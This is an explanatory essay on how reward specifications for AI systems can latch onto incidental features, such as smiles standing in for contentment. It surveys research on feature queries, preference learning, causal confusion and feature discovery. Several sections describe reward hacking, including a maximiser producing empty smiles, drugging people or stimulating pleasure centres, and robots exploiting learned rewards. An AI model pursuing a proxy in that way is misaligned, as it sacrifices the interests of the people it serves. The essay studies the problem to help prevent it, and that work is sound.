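# Telling the features people endorse from incidental ones when specifying what an AI system should preserve or maximise

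## How a goal can rest on the wrong feature

Developers who give an AI system a goal have to state it in terms the system can detect or measure. If the goal is to make people happy, they can supply a count of smiles, a survey result, or examples that people have labelled good and bad, from which the system forms its own measure. All of these rely on features, which are properties of an outcome that can be present, absent or a matter of degree, such as whether a person smiles or how warm a room is. People care about only some features of a good outcome, but in ordinary life the other features tend to occur alongside them. Examples drawn from ordinary life therefore don't show which features people care about, and a system that learns from those examples can settle on the wrong ones.

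### Clicks, smiles and contentment

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives an example in *Reward splintering for AI design*. A system deals with a series of people, each of whom clicks a button afterwards to say whether they were happy or disappointed with the encounter. The click sets the system's reward. Later the system's model of the world gains a second feature, whether the person smiled, and in the old records smiles match happy clicks almost perfectly. So the reward may have been about the click all along, or the smile, or some mixture of the two. Neither is quite what people mean by happiness, which Armstrong takes them to value as an inner state. We can add that state as a third feature, called contentment, and assume that it also agreed with the other two throughout training.

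Nothing goes wrong while the features agree, but the agreement is easy to break. A smiling person may leave before filling in the survey, and a bored one may click at random. Someone with frozen facial muscles can be happy and never smile, and a trivial program can print "I am happy" for ever. Armstrong uses the term "splintering" for cases like these, where features that used to occur together no longer do.

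### Why more examples of the same kind do not help

A reward function is the rule that gives each outcome a score, which the system works to raise. In the simplest kind, each feature has a feature weight, a number saying how much it adds to the score or takes from it. With two features, each counting 1 if present and 0 if absent, the rule is:

score = w1 × smile + w2 × contentment

A system might be trained on 100 cases to predict a score from two features, whether a person smiled and whether they were content, with weights w1 and w2. In 60 cases the person smiled and was content, and the developers scored the outcome 1. In the other 40 the person neither smiled nor was content, and the score was 0. Those 40 cases don't constrain the weights, because both features are zero. The 60 good cases require only that w1 + w2 = 1. The system can therefore fit the data exactly with all the weight on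 the smile, all of it on contentment, or any split between them.

An outcome with a smile but no contentment scores w1, which can be anything from 0 to 1 if neither weight is negative. Ten thousand more cases of the old kind would not narrow that range, because each would repeat the same equation. A single case of the new kind would determine w1 if it were labelled by someone who knows what they want. If the label is 0, then w1 is 0 and the score depends only on contentment.

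A learning procedure will still return an answer. One that prefers small weights, as many standard ones do, gives each feature a weight of 0.5. Another might favour whichever feature is easier to detect, which would put contentment at a disadvantage because no camera records it. A procedure's built-in preference for some answers over others is its inductive bias, and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out how much depends on it in *Magical Categories* (2008). A black-and-white picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into "smile" and "not smile". Each labelled picture rules out half of the sortings that remain. Any feasible number of labels still leaves a vast number of sortings, so the choice of one depends almost entirely on the inductive bias, and nothing guarantees that this bias matches what people care about.

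People even chose the two features for the formula. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong described pictures of two stacked digits, either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see a top digit and a bottom digit, but a program could sort the pictures just as well by the upper left curve of one zero, or by any of hundreds of other fragments.

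Experiments have produced the same failure. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to predict the reward in simple games. In one game, an agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid and earns 1 for reaching a goal block, which it then covers. The network instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 otherwise. This matched the real reward in the training game because an agent standing on the block hides it. When the researchers deleted the block, the network's output was close to 1, as though the agent had reached the goal. When they added a second block, the output stayed near 0 even when the agent was on the first. In the Atari game Seaquest, the network's predictions depended mostly on the score display.

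The labels in these experiments were exact, so the wrong rule did not come from careless human judging. Agents trained on it still did about as well as agents trained on the true rule, even with the second block in place. To describe a catastrophic failure, Michaud and his co-authors had to imagine an object that destroys goal blocks. Whether a wrong feature causes harm depends on what the system later encounters and what it is able to do.

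### Four statuses a feature can have

Suppose Armstrong's system runs a help desk. Callers want to come away content. Contentment is an endorsed feature, one that a person would, on reflection, want to count for its own sake when outcomes are judged. Callers also want a short wait, but only because waiting annoys them and takes up their time. A short wait is therefore a means feature, wanted because it leads to something else. The smile is an incidental feature because it accompanies good outcomes in the examples but people do not care about it. Callers may also give better ratings to a system that praises their questions, and still say that praise should not affect the rating. Flattery is then a disowned influence, one that sways people's choices although on reflection they say it should not.

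One can often tell a means feature from an endorsed one by imagining that everything else stays the same. If a caller wouldn't mind a long wait that had no bad effects on her and left her just as content, she wanted a short wait only as a means. A goal that includes a means feature assumes that the feature leads to what people want, and the system will keep pursuing the feature after that assumption stops being true. Whether a feature is endorsed or a means also depends on the person, so two callers may differ. A feature can also be both, as with health, which people want for itself and for what it lets them do.

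"Endorsed" here draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which distinguishes wanting something from wanting to want it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. An observer who watched only what the addict takes would learn about only the first desire.

A feature can influence a person's choices without her endorsing it. Suppose a person sees 100 pairs of replies, alike except that one reply in each pair flatters her, and she picks the flattering one 80 times. An accurate model of her choices must give flattery a positive weight, yet she may be right when she says that flattery should count for nothing. Collecting more of her choices would measure flattery's influence more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether she endorses that influence. She may also care a great deal about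 honesty, but her choices won't show it if the replies she compared were all equally honest.

Reflection does not always give an answer. People with anterograde amnesia cannot form new memories, and Armstrong asks whether they can be truly happy. The question matters much more when happiness is an AI system's goal than when only the meaning of the word "happy" is at stake, because a definition that excludes these people leaves the system free to sacrifice their happiness to other goals. Armstrong would include them. He proposes extending such concepts using what he calls meta-preferences, such as consistency, respect for the individual and simplicity. He accepts that these sometimes give more than one answer, and in those cases he would use a cautious mix of them.

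### Maximising and preserving

How much damage a wrong feature does depends on the system's job. A maximiser, a system built to push its score as high as it can, goes wrong by pushing up the wrong feature, and even a small error in how the score weights features can make it do this. Suppose the score adds up 0.2 for each smile and 0.8 for each contented person, so that four-fifths of the weight is on the right feature. Suppose also that making a person content, who then smiles as well, takes 10 units of effort, while producing a smile without contentment takes 1. With 100 units, the system can make 10 people content, for a score of 10, or produce 100 smiles without contentment, for a score of 20, so it will produce the smiles. With these amounts of effort, any weight above 0.1 on the smile gives the same result.

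The sum also shows why a clean training record is little reassurance. Maximising moves the system towards cases where the features no longer occur together, because the score is easiest to raise there. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a space with three axes: how many human-shaped objects seem to show positive emotion, how large they are on average, and how much they matter morally. Nearly all human experience sits in one small region, where the objects are people about two metres tall. The highest counts lie far outside it, among tiny objects that matter very little. If one route to a high count is forbidden, the system can still pursue it by another. If the rules require real humans, the system can drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly.

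Developers may also ask a system to carry out a task while preserving what people care about. They want to avoid harmful side effects, meaning changes that the stated goal neither required nor ruled out. Such a system can go wrong by protecting a feature that does not matter or by failing to protect one that does. For example, a system told to shorten a help desk's queues without reducing the number of smiles at the counter will not move the service to the telephone, even though no caller would mind. If contentment is missing from the list of protected features, the system may shorten the queues by hurrying people off the line without breaking any rule.

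The two mistakes differ in how easily people notice them. If the system blocks someone's harmless plan, that person will complain, but a loss in a feature that nobody listed may go unnoticed for a long time. A preserver puts an unlisted feature at risk only where its task happens to affect that feature, whereas a maximiser that gives some weight to smiles always has a reason to look for smiles without contentment. A preserver can also work from a list alone as long as it can keep everything on it, while a maximiser also needs weights that are nearly right.

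### Where the problem came from

The smile has been the standard example of a goal resting on the wrong feature since the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed replacing laws for robots with emotions. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and developers would then hard-wire the result as the values of more intelligent machines. Hibbard warned that maximising average happiness might reward the deaths of unhappy people. Yudkowsky, in a draft chapter of 2006, asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a contradiction, because a machine able to take over the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a face. Yudkowsky answered in 2008 that telling two pictures apart is trivial and beside the point. What matters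 is whether the machine's learned rule counts the smiley as happiness, and if training never included a tiny smiley, a rule that counts it and a rule that excludes it fit the training data equally well. Hibbard had meanwhile suggested that human agreement should keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness, and Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce whatever resembled agreement. Yudkowsky's position is logically stronger, since being able to draw a distinction does not supply a reason to act on it. Hibbard later published a note titled *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) still uses the example, as a case of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its reward without achieving the intended goal.

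Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, framed the dispute as a research problem. In his example, a training set contains happy people, rated high, and people in pointless suffering, rated low. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. Developers could easily forget to include a low-rated mechanical doll that proclaims happiness, because the case seems too obvious. A safe learner would have to detect a dimension on which its training data are uninformative and query its operators about it. Soares noted that the data are uninformative on countless dimensions, so the system might spend a week on wind patterns and another on elevation, and only ask whether brains are necessary long after the programmers have lost interest. Taylor (2016) listed detecting such ambiguous cases first among eight research topics for safe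 machine learning.

Researchers have since taken six main views of what to do. The most direct approach is to ask people which features matter. A second infers the features from people's choices and then has people check the result. Armstrong would keep every interpretation that fits the data until some case distinguishes between them. Others would have the system preserve everything that people have not explicitly allowed it to change, so that nobody has to list what matters. A fifth group uses the concepts that a trained system has already learned from human language and behaviour, and tries to tie the goal to the right one. Sceptics of all these methods argue that no list of features will ever be enough. Much of the disagreement is about whether people can say which features they care about, whether a description in words picks out the right variable inside the system, and whether the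 match improves as the system gains experience of human concepts.

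## Asking people which features matter

The most direct way to find out which features people care about is to ask them. A system that learns from people's choices has to infer why they made them, and many different reasons can fit the same choices. The person who made a choice usually has some idea of her reason and can state it in a few words.

Suppose a shopper compares two jackets. Jacket A is 3 points warmer than jacket B on some scale, and its colour is 2 points brighter. If w1 is the weight on warmth and w2 the weight on colour, A's score exceeds B's by 3w1 + 2w2. A comparison query asks only which of two outcomes a person prefers. If she answers that A is better than B, the system learns that

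3w1 + 2w2 > 0

This leaves half of all possible pairs of weights. She may want warmth and not care about colour (w1 = 1, w2 = 0), or the other way round. She may dislike warmth and put up with it for the colour (w1 = −1, w2 = 2). If she adds that colour did not matter, then w2 is 0, the inequality reduces to 3w1 > 0, and w1 must be positive. Doubling every weight would not change any ranking, so the system has nothing more to learn about these two features.

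Comparisons alone could get close to the same result. The system could ask her to choose between a warmer jacket and a brighter one, varying how much warmer or brighter they are. Each answer would show whether colour matters to her more or less than a certain amount. Ten perfectly chosen questions would narrow the range of possible weights for colour to about a thousandth of its original size, but never to zero, and each additional feature would need its own questions.

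Feature queries, which ask people whether or how much a named feature matters, also work where comparisons fail. If smiles and contentment always occur together, for example, people can still say how much each one matters, without anyone having to find a person who smiles while unhappy. People can also use these queries to reject influences on their choices that they don't endorse, such as flattery. Both uses assume that people know their own reasons, which is disputed.

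### Asking for the reason behind a choice

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) applied feature queries to reward functions. Researchers had already used these queries to train classifiers and to teach robots skills. The paper's example is a car that should drive the way its passenger likes. The car's reward function has seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and how well it keeps to the centre of its lane.

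The system starts with a probability for each possible set of weights. It shows the passenger two simulated drives, asks which she prefers, and then asks which feature was most responsible for her preference. It raises the probability of the weights that would make both answers likely and lowers the probability of the others. The system then looks for the pair of drives for which her answers should narrow the possibilities most, and asks again.

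To learn from the second answer, the system needs a model of how people decide which feature to name. Basu and colleagues assume that the probability depends on a feature's weight and on how far the two drives differ on that feature:

probability of naming a feature ∝ exp(β × weight × difference)

Here β measures how reliably people answer. At 0 they name features at random, and as it rises they more often name the one that contributed most. Suppose the score depends on only two features, speed with a weight of 0.8 and lane-keeping with a weight of 0.2, and the drives differ by 1 in speed and 6 in lane-keeping. Speed then contributes 0.8 to the difference in score and lane-keeping contributes 1.2. With β at 2.5, a value the researchers used, the passenger names lane-keeping about 73 per cent of the time, although she cares more about speed. Her answer is about one pair of drives, so it shouldn't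 be read as a ranking of what she cares about. It also makes large weights on the other features less likely, but doesn't rule those features out as "colour did not matter" rules out colour.

In simulations with 20 different sets of true weights, the added question brought the system closer to the true weights than comparisons alone, even when the simulated users made mistakes. Basu and colleagues then had ten students answer 20 queries of each type. In ten new traffic situations, the students chose a drive based on the weights learned with feature queries over one based on the weights learned without them 74 per cent of the time.

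Some of that advantage may come from the extra question letting each query collect two answers instead of one. The extra question also seemed to improve the comparisons themselves. In a pilot with a few users, people made fewer errors in choosing between drives when they also had to name a feature. The researchers suggest this is because their system picked pairs that differed on only a few features, which are easier to compare.

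### What people leave unsaid

If someone explains that she prefers a mushroom for its colour and shape, she also implies that its weight made no difference. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) bases a learning method on this inference. A person chooses between two items and describes the features that decided her choice. The system then generates new pairs by swapping the values of the features she did not mention, on the assumption that her preference would stay the same.

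Suppose the shopper says only that she chose jacket A for its warmth. The system invents a second pair with the jackets' colours swapped and assumes that she would still choose the warmer one. This pair gives 3w1 − 2w2 > 0. Adding this to the original inequality gives 6w1 > 0, so w1 is positive, as it was when she said that colour did not matter. But the weight on colour can still lie anywhere between −1.5w1 and 1.5w1. A standard learning procedure would put it at 0, because the two pairs together favour neither sign, but later comparisons could move it.

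Peng and colleagues chose this cautious version over one that treats an unmentioned feature as irrelevant everywhere. Someone comparing two edible mushrooms wouldn't mention poison, and a system that took this as general indifference to poison could do serious harm. Under the cautious rule, the system only swaps one mushroom's "not poisonous" for the other's, which changes nothing.

To test the method, the researchers described each mushroom by six features: texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. Each feature had three possible values, and a mushroom's score was a weighted sum. Some of the true reward functions depended on all six features, some on three and some on only one. The system could also ask about one feature at a time, for example whether the person preferred the colour of mushroom A or of mushroom B. With simulated answers, these questions and the invented pairs each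 improved on plain comparisons, and the two together did best.

The gains were largest when few features mattered, perhaps because the system could then invent more new pairs. If two mushrooms differ on all six features and the person mentions one, the system can swap some or all of the other five between them in 31 ways, each giving a new pair. If she mentions three, it gets seven new pairs, and if she mentions all six, it gets none. The result is encouraging if people's preferences in real tasks usually depend on a few features, as Peng and colleagues believe.

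The researchers also ran the mushroom task with 36 people recruited online, in three groups of 12. One group only compared mushrooms, another also gave a preference on each feature, and the last did both and described the important features in words. Each person answered 30 questions. The system again learned best from the group that gave descriptions, especially when few features counted. But the researchers had trained everyone to calculate a "tastiness" score from a given reward function and answer accordingly, so the answers didn't reflect people's own tastes. The experiment shows that people can pass on which features count when they have just been told, but not whether they can work this out for themselves.

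The evidence on effort is weaker. People who gave a preference on every feature found the task harder and took longer than those who only compared mushrooms. People who also wrote descriptions did not differ significantly from the comparison group on either measure. This is odd, because they did everything the feature-preference group did and more. With 12 people in a group, it may be due to chance.

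People also leave out what seems too obvious to mention. The developers in Soares's example forgot the mechanical doll for this reason. Similarly, someone explaining why she prefers one outcome to another probably won't say that the people in both are alive. The cautious rule keeps the system from drawing the wrong conclusion from her silence, but the system still learns nothing about a feature that may matter more to her than any she named.

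### Asking why a feature matters

People can answer a feature query truthfully and still name a means feature, such as the help-desk caller's short wait. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney dealt with the same problem in human planning in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992). He distinguished fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake in the decision at hand, from means objectives, which they want as a way to achieve something else.

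Asking repeatedly why an objective matters helps separate fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from those that matter only as a means to something else. A help-desk manager might say that she wants more staff to shorten the queue, and a shorter queue so that callers wait less. Waiting matters to her because it annoys people and takes up their time. If she can say only that annoyance is bad in itself, then avoiding it is a fundamental objective. She may be able to give a further reason why callers' time matters. Asking her only whether each of these things mattered would not have separated them, because she would have said yes every time.

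The chain of questions can also go too far. Callers' time matters because they have lives to lead, and after a few more questions the questioner would reach something like "a good life", which is not useful for scoring a help desk. The questioner has to stop at an objective that the decision can substantially affect, and judging where to stop takes some skill.

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) build on Keeney's approach to give a procedure for people with no training in reward design. In their driving example, people list what they want from a trip and ask why each item is important. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" serve the fundamental objective of minimising time, while "avoid tolls" serves that of minimising cost. People then find a measurable stand-in for each fundamental objective, which Shi and Knox call an outcome variable, such as trip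 duration in seconds for time or a satisfaction score for the passenger's comfort.

That score is much like the happy click in Armstrong's example, and it can diverge from comfort in the same way. Shi and Knox recommend several stand-ins, chosen so that a system could exploit all of them at once only by coming close to the real objective. This makes cheating harder, but somebody has to know which kinds to guard against.

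The list of outcome variables is usually longer than necessary, because some variables cause others. Shi and Knox therefore draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects and give each variable a cost, such as the expense of measuring it. A variable is covered if the designers select it, or if it has direct causes and all of them are covered. Suppose route length and congestion together determine both trip duration and fuel use. Measuring length costs 1, congestion 2, duration 2 and fuel use 5. The designers could cover duration and fuel use by measuring both directly, at a cost of 7, or by measuring length and congestion, at a cost of 3.

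Shi and Knox prove that finding the cheapest selection is equivalent to finding the cheapest way to block every route through a network, a standard problem with fast solutions. They do not prove that the selected variables rank trips as people would. Trip time depends on the route's length multiplied by the minutes each mile takes, and no weighted sum of length and congestion reproduces that in general. The selection step can also undo the earlier questioning. People replaced "avoid traffic" with "minimise time" because they cared about avoiding traffic only as a way to save time, but the procedure may put traffic back into the score because it is cheaper to measure.

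The system finds the weights last, by having people choose between invented trips, such as one that saves ten minutes and one that saves four dollars. As with the jackets, each answer rules out the weights on one side of a boundary, and the system picks trips that put the boundary near the middle of the remaining weights. The number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of features, a guarantee that Shi and Knox take from existing optimisation methods.

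The guarantee assumes that every answer is correct. If a person answers each question correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 20 right is only about 36 per cent. A single wrong answer permanently rules out the true weights, whereas in the system that Basu and colleagues built it only lowers their probability, so the system can recover. Shi and Knox report no experiments, with people or in simulation, so the case for the whole procedure is still theoretical.

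Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested a related procedure in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. One language model played a person with a stake in a task, and another helped it turn its objectives into a short list of measurable features. The system then learned the weights from comparisons of imagined outcomes that differed on at most two features. The tasks were setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to people with diabetes and driving on a motorway. The resulting reward functions were closer to the true ones than those a language model wrote directly. Even when given a very detailed description of the true reward function, the model often did no better than with no description. This suggests using words to find the features and comparisons to set the weights. But simulated users and a language model supplied the answers, so the experiments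 don't show how well people would do either part.

### How the wording changes the answer

Small changes in a question can alter what people's answers reveal. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this on comparison questions in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In their game, a vehicle loses a point for every move and gains points for collecting coins and, most of all, reaching a goal. Participants learned these rules and then compared short stretches of driving. In one stretch, the vehicle might collect a coin but move away from the goal, while in the other it heads straight for the goal. The first is better if people add up the points within each stretch, but the second is better if they judge how well the driver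 is playing.

Nine people answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", nine said which path had "better immediate outcomes", and nine said which reflected "better decision-making". Asking about immediate outcomes shifted answers slightly towards adding up points, and the effect was statistically significant. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect.

The researchers then added tunnels that carried the vehicle to a random place, and tested each wording on ten people. They asked some people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping they would consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it collected. The wording had no significant effect on whether people did this, but it significantly shifted answers towards judging the quality of the decisions, which the researchers had not intended. Training people in how to judge the paths had larger effects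 than rewording the question, at least when they judged paths in the same game.

Each wording was tested on nine or ten people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so a real effect of wording cannot come from differences in what people valued. The effect of wording also matters for means features. A person may prefer the path towards the goal because getting closer helps her reach it. If the learning system is built to assume that she added up the points within the stretch, it can account for her choice only by assigning value to closeness itself.

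The experiments did not vary the wording of feature queries, but older survey research gives reason to expect that wording would affect the answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews findings that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when told of a 90 per cent survival rate than when told of a 10 per cent death rate, although the two are the same. Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking the same question in equivalent wordings and giving less weight to answers that change. A designer could do this with feature queries by asking a caller whether a friendly greeting matters to her and, later, whether she would mind losing it.

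Two people may understand a feature's name differently, and repeating the question won't reveal this because each may answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues note, for example, that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. A system that averages their answers gives a weight to a feature that neither had in mind.

Designers can also word questions to direct people's attention to particular features. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), people say which of two situations better respects a single named feature, so they can ignore everything else. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) found in *Asking Smarter Questions* that telling people which features to attend to before a comparison helped a robot recover the right reward.

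### Features missing from the list

Asking people about a feature requires having a name for it. Basu and colleagues say the main limit of their method is that it needs features that people can interpret and that someone can explain to them. Features learned by a neural network often don't meet this requirement. Peng and colleagues start from a fixed list of features and assume that the system can match a person's words to the right entry. According to *FaST* (2025), earlier feature-based reward models also take the relevant features as given and offer no method for finding them. Shi and Knox do include a method for listing features, but they assume that every fundamental objective has a measurable proxy, and they advise people to reconsider any objective that lacks one.

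Some preferences may not break down into features. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about size, colour or bounce. Even if she answered every question about those features honestly, her answers would not explain her preference.

An incomplete list of features can mislead the system as well as leave something out. Suppose the help desk's list contains waiting time and smiles but not contentment. A caller compares two calls with equal waits, and prefers the one that left her content and smiling to the one that did neither. When the system asks which feature was most responsible for her preference, only the smile differs among the listed features. If she names it, the system will treat an incidental feature as her reason, with more confidence than the comparison alone would justify.

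She could instead answer "I don't know", as the students in the driving study could. In Basu and colleagues' model of how people answer, this means that the listed features contributed about equally to the choice. Neither answer would signal to the system that contentment was missing from the list.

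## Finding features in people's choices and checking them

People choose between whole outcomes, so anything that matters to them can affect the choice, whether or not anyone has a name for it. For example, a caller who prefers the call that left her content gives evidence about contentment even if nobody has listed it as a feature. This is the strongest reason to start from behaviour. If the records are detailed enough, analysts can look for what the chosen outcomes have in common, and may find features that neither the developers nor the people choosing would have thought to mention. People then only have to judge those features, which is less work than drawing up a complete list.

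The data are also plentiful. Companies that build language models collect votes on which of two replies is better, and a voter doesn't have to explain her choice or even know the reason for it.

### Fitting weights to comparisons

The standard model of such choices, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that people usually choose the outcome with the higher score but sometimes don't. The chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

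probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A's score is 1 higher, and to 95 per cent if A's score is 3 higher. How often people choose A therefore shows how much better they find it.

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. In the earlier example of 100 pairs of replies that differ only in flattery, the person picked the flattering reply 80 times. If flattery has weight w, the flattering reply scores w higher than the other, and she picks it with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w)). The probability of her record is proportional to p^80 × (1 − p)^20, which is highest when p is 0.8. That makes w the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. With many features, a computer searches for the best set of weights together.

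Developers often replace the weighted sum with a neural network, called a reward model, that scores the whole reply. They fit it to people's choices in the same way, but without specifying any features.

The fit is still no better than the comparisons it is based on. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs of calls, one call had both a smile and contentment and the other had neither, and the person chose the call with both 80 times. As with the labelled cases earlier, these choices would fix only the sum of the two weights, at 1.39.

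### Why an accurate fit can still be wrong

Michaud and colleagues give the example of a system learning from a human driver. A dashboard light comes on whenever she brakes, so the system may learn to reward braking when the light is on. Researchers call this causal confusion because the learned rule relies on something that accompanies the real reason for a choice.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They generated the preferences from a known reward function, so they could compare the learned rewards with the true one. After training on more than 52,000 pairs, the learned reward functions correctly predicted 93 to 98 per cent of the preferences in pairs they had not seen. Yet robots trained on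 the learned rewards succeeded less often than robots trained on the true reward: 10 per cent of the time against 83 for reaching, 60 against 99 for feeding, and 1 against 97 for scratching. The learned functions also scored the failing robots above the successful ones, so the poor results came from the learned rewards and not from how well the robots had learned to maximise them.

The feeding task shows how this can happen. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative when the spoon is behind it. A correct score, such as −|d|, falls as the spoon moves away in either direction. In most of the training examples the spoon approached from the front, where −d ranks positions the same way. But when the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, −|d| is −20 and −d is +20, which is higher than the 0 for reaching the mouth. The learned reward had the same error and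 favoured moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

In the reaching task, the system also received the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, which did not affect the true reward. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Its performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed these irrelevant inputs, and worsened as they left more of them in. Testing the models on unseen pairs did not reliably reveal the problem, because those pairs came from the same source as the training pairs and the same features occurred together in both. Some models with over 99 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs still produced robots that failed.

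Small details can decide which incidental feature a system picks up. The network that Michaud and colleagues trained on Seaquest could rely on the score display because the display changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout, another Atari game, the display changes one step late, so it could not help predict the reward, and the network followed the ball. Even a correct reward function does not prevent every such mistake. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the game CoinRun, where the coin always lay to the right and agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin.

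### Discovering features in human feedback

With a list of the features behind people's choices, an analyst might spot the incidental ones before training a system on those choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, built a three-step method that produces such a list without a predefined set of features. Each item in their data contains a prompt, two replies and a record of which reply a person chose.

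First, the researchers turn each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one reply's embedding from the other's. The result captures how the replies differ, but people can't read it. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each difference from an average of four out of 32 components. Because the network uses so few at a time, each component tends to stand for one recurring kind of difference, such as the use of emojis.

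Next, a language model looks at five pairs in which a component is especially strong and describes how the replies differ. Using only this description, another language model judges which reply in each of up to 300 new pairs shows more of the feature. The researchers keep the description if these judgements correlate significantly with the component, though they accept that a short description rarely captures everything a component responds to.

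In the last step, the researchers fit a version of the choice model above to people's choices, which gives a weight for each named feature. They hold the difference in length between replies constant because people often favour longer ones. They report each weight as a change in a reply's predicted chance of being chosen.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare models; Community Alignment; HH-RLHF; PRISM, which also recorded participants' stated priorities; Reddit; PKU-SafeRLHF; and the Tulu 3 mixture. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. On a scale where chance scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672 and a reward model 0.766. By the researchers' calculation, the features recovered 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over chance,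 and 84 per cent of what the full embeddings could achieve. That is a lot for about four readable features per pair, but the reward model still uses information that the features leave out.

Some of the Community Alignment annotators also wrote explanations, which the method did not use. A language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features in 60 per cent of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33 per cent for four inactive features chosen at random.

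People's preferences differed sharply between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a reply on Reddit and LMArena and hurt it in HH-RLHF. On LMArena, refusing a request had the largest effect, lowering a reply's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. When the researchers read the pairs with the strongest values for this feature, they found replies that rightly refused toxic requests losing to replies that often contained unsafe material.

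The method can reveal a feature that nobody listed, but only if the replies differ in that feature, which depends on how they were generated. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its replies from 21 models, and those replies differed mainly in style, tone and whether they answered at all. Community Alignment asked one model for four replies reflecting diverse values, and these differed more in content.

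A discovered feature may also be incidental. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75 per cent of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggested that people disliked these replies because sustainability had nothing to do with the question. A reward model trained on the votes could learn to penalise sustainability even where it was relevant. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features correlate with choices and may not cause them.

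### Testing an explanation by editing replies

One way to get closer to causes is to change a single feature and see what happens. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this to reward models in *RewardExplainer*. They train a language model, the explainer, to read two replies and suggest which behaviours led a reward model to score one higher. Another language model adds each suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, adding the behaviour should raise the score and removing it should lower the score. The researchers then train the explainer to favour explanations that pass both tests.

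On 300 unseen pairs for each of three reward models, 38 to 48 per cent of the trained explainers' suggestions passed both tests. The pass rate was 35 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, and 19 to 23 per cent for an earlier method with a fixed list of attributes. The tests are lenient because a change of any size counts. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about a quarter of suggestions would pass.

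The edits can also change more than the named behaviour. In one example, the question is why cattle can fly, and the reward model's scores are explained as a preference for answering directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled reply raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. But the original reply had suggested that cattle have wings, so the new sentence also made it more accurate. We cannot tell from this edit alone whether the reward model responded to the directness or the accuracy.

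The researchers then used the explanations to retrain the reward models. For one model, they identified six suspect behaviours: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, straying into neighbouring topics, sounding decisive, and adding precise statements of uncertainty. They added such behaviours to replies that people had rejected and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better reply. As a control, they trained copies on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives the scores that He and colleagues report on RewardHackBench, a test of whether reward models resist superficial tricks.

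| Reward model | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Targeted training did best each time, but ordinary data accounted for more than half of every gain. Knowing the suspect behaviours added about 3 points for FsfairX, 2.5 for RM-Mistral and less than half a point for Skywork. On a second test of bias, it added more for the first two models, about 5 and 4 points, and again very little for Skywork. General judging ability changed little.

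### Who decides that a feature is unwanted

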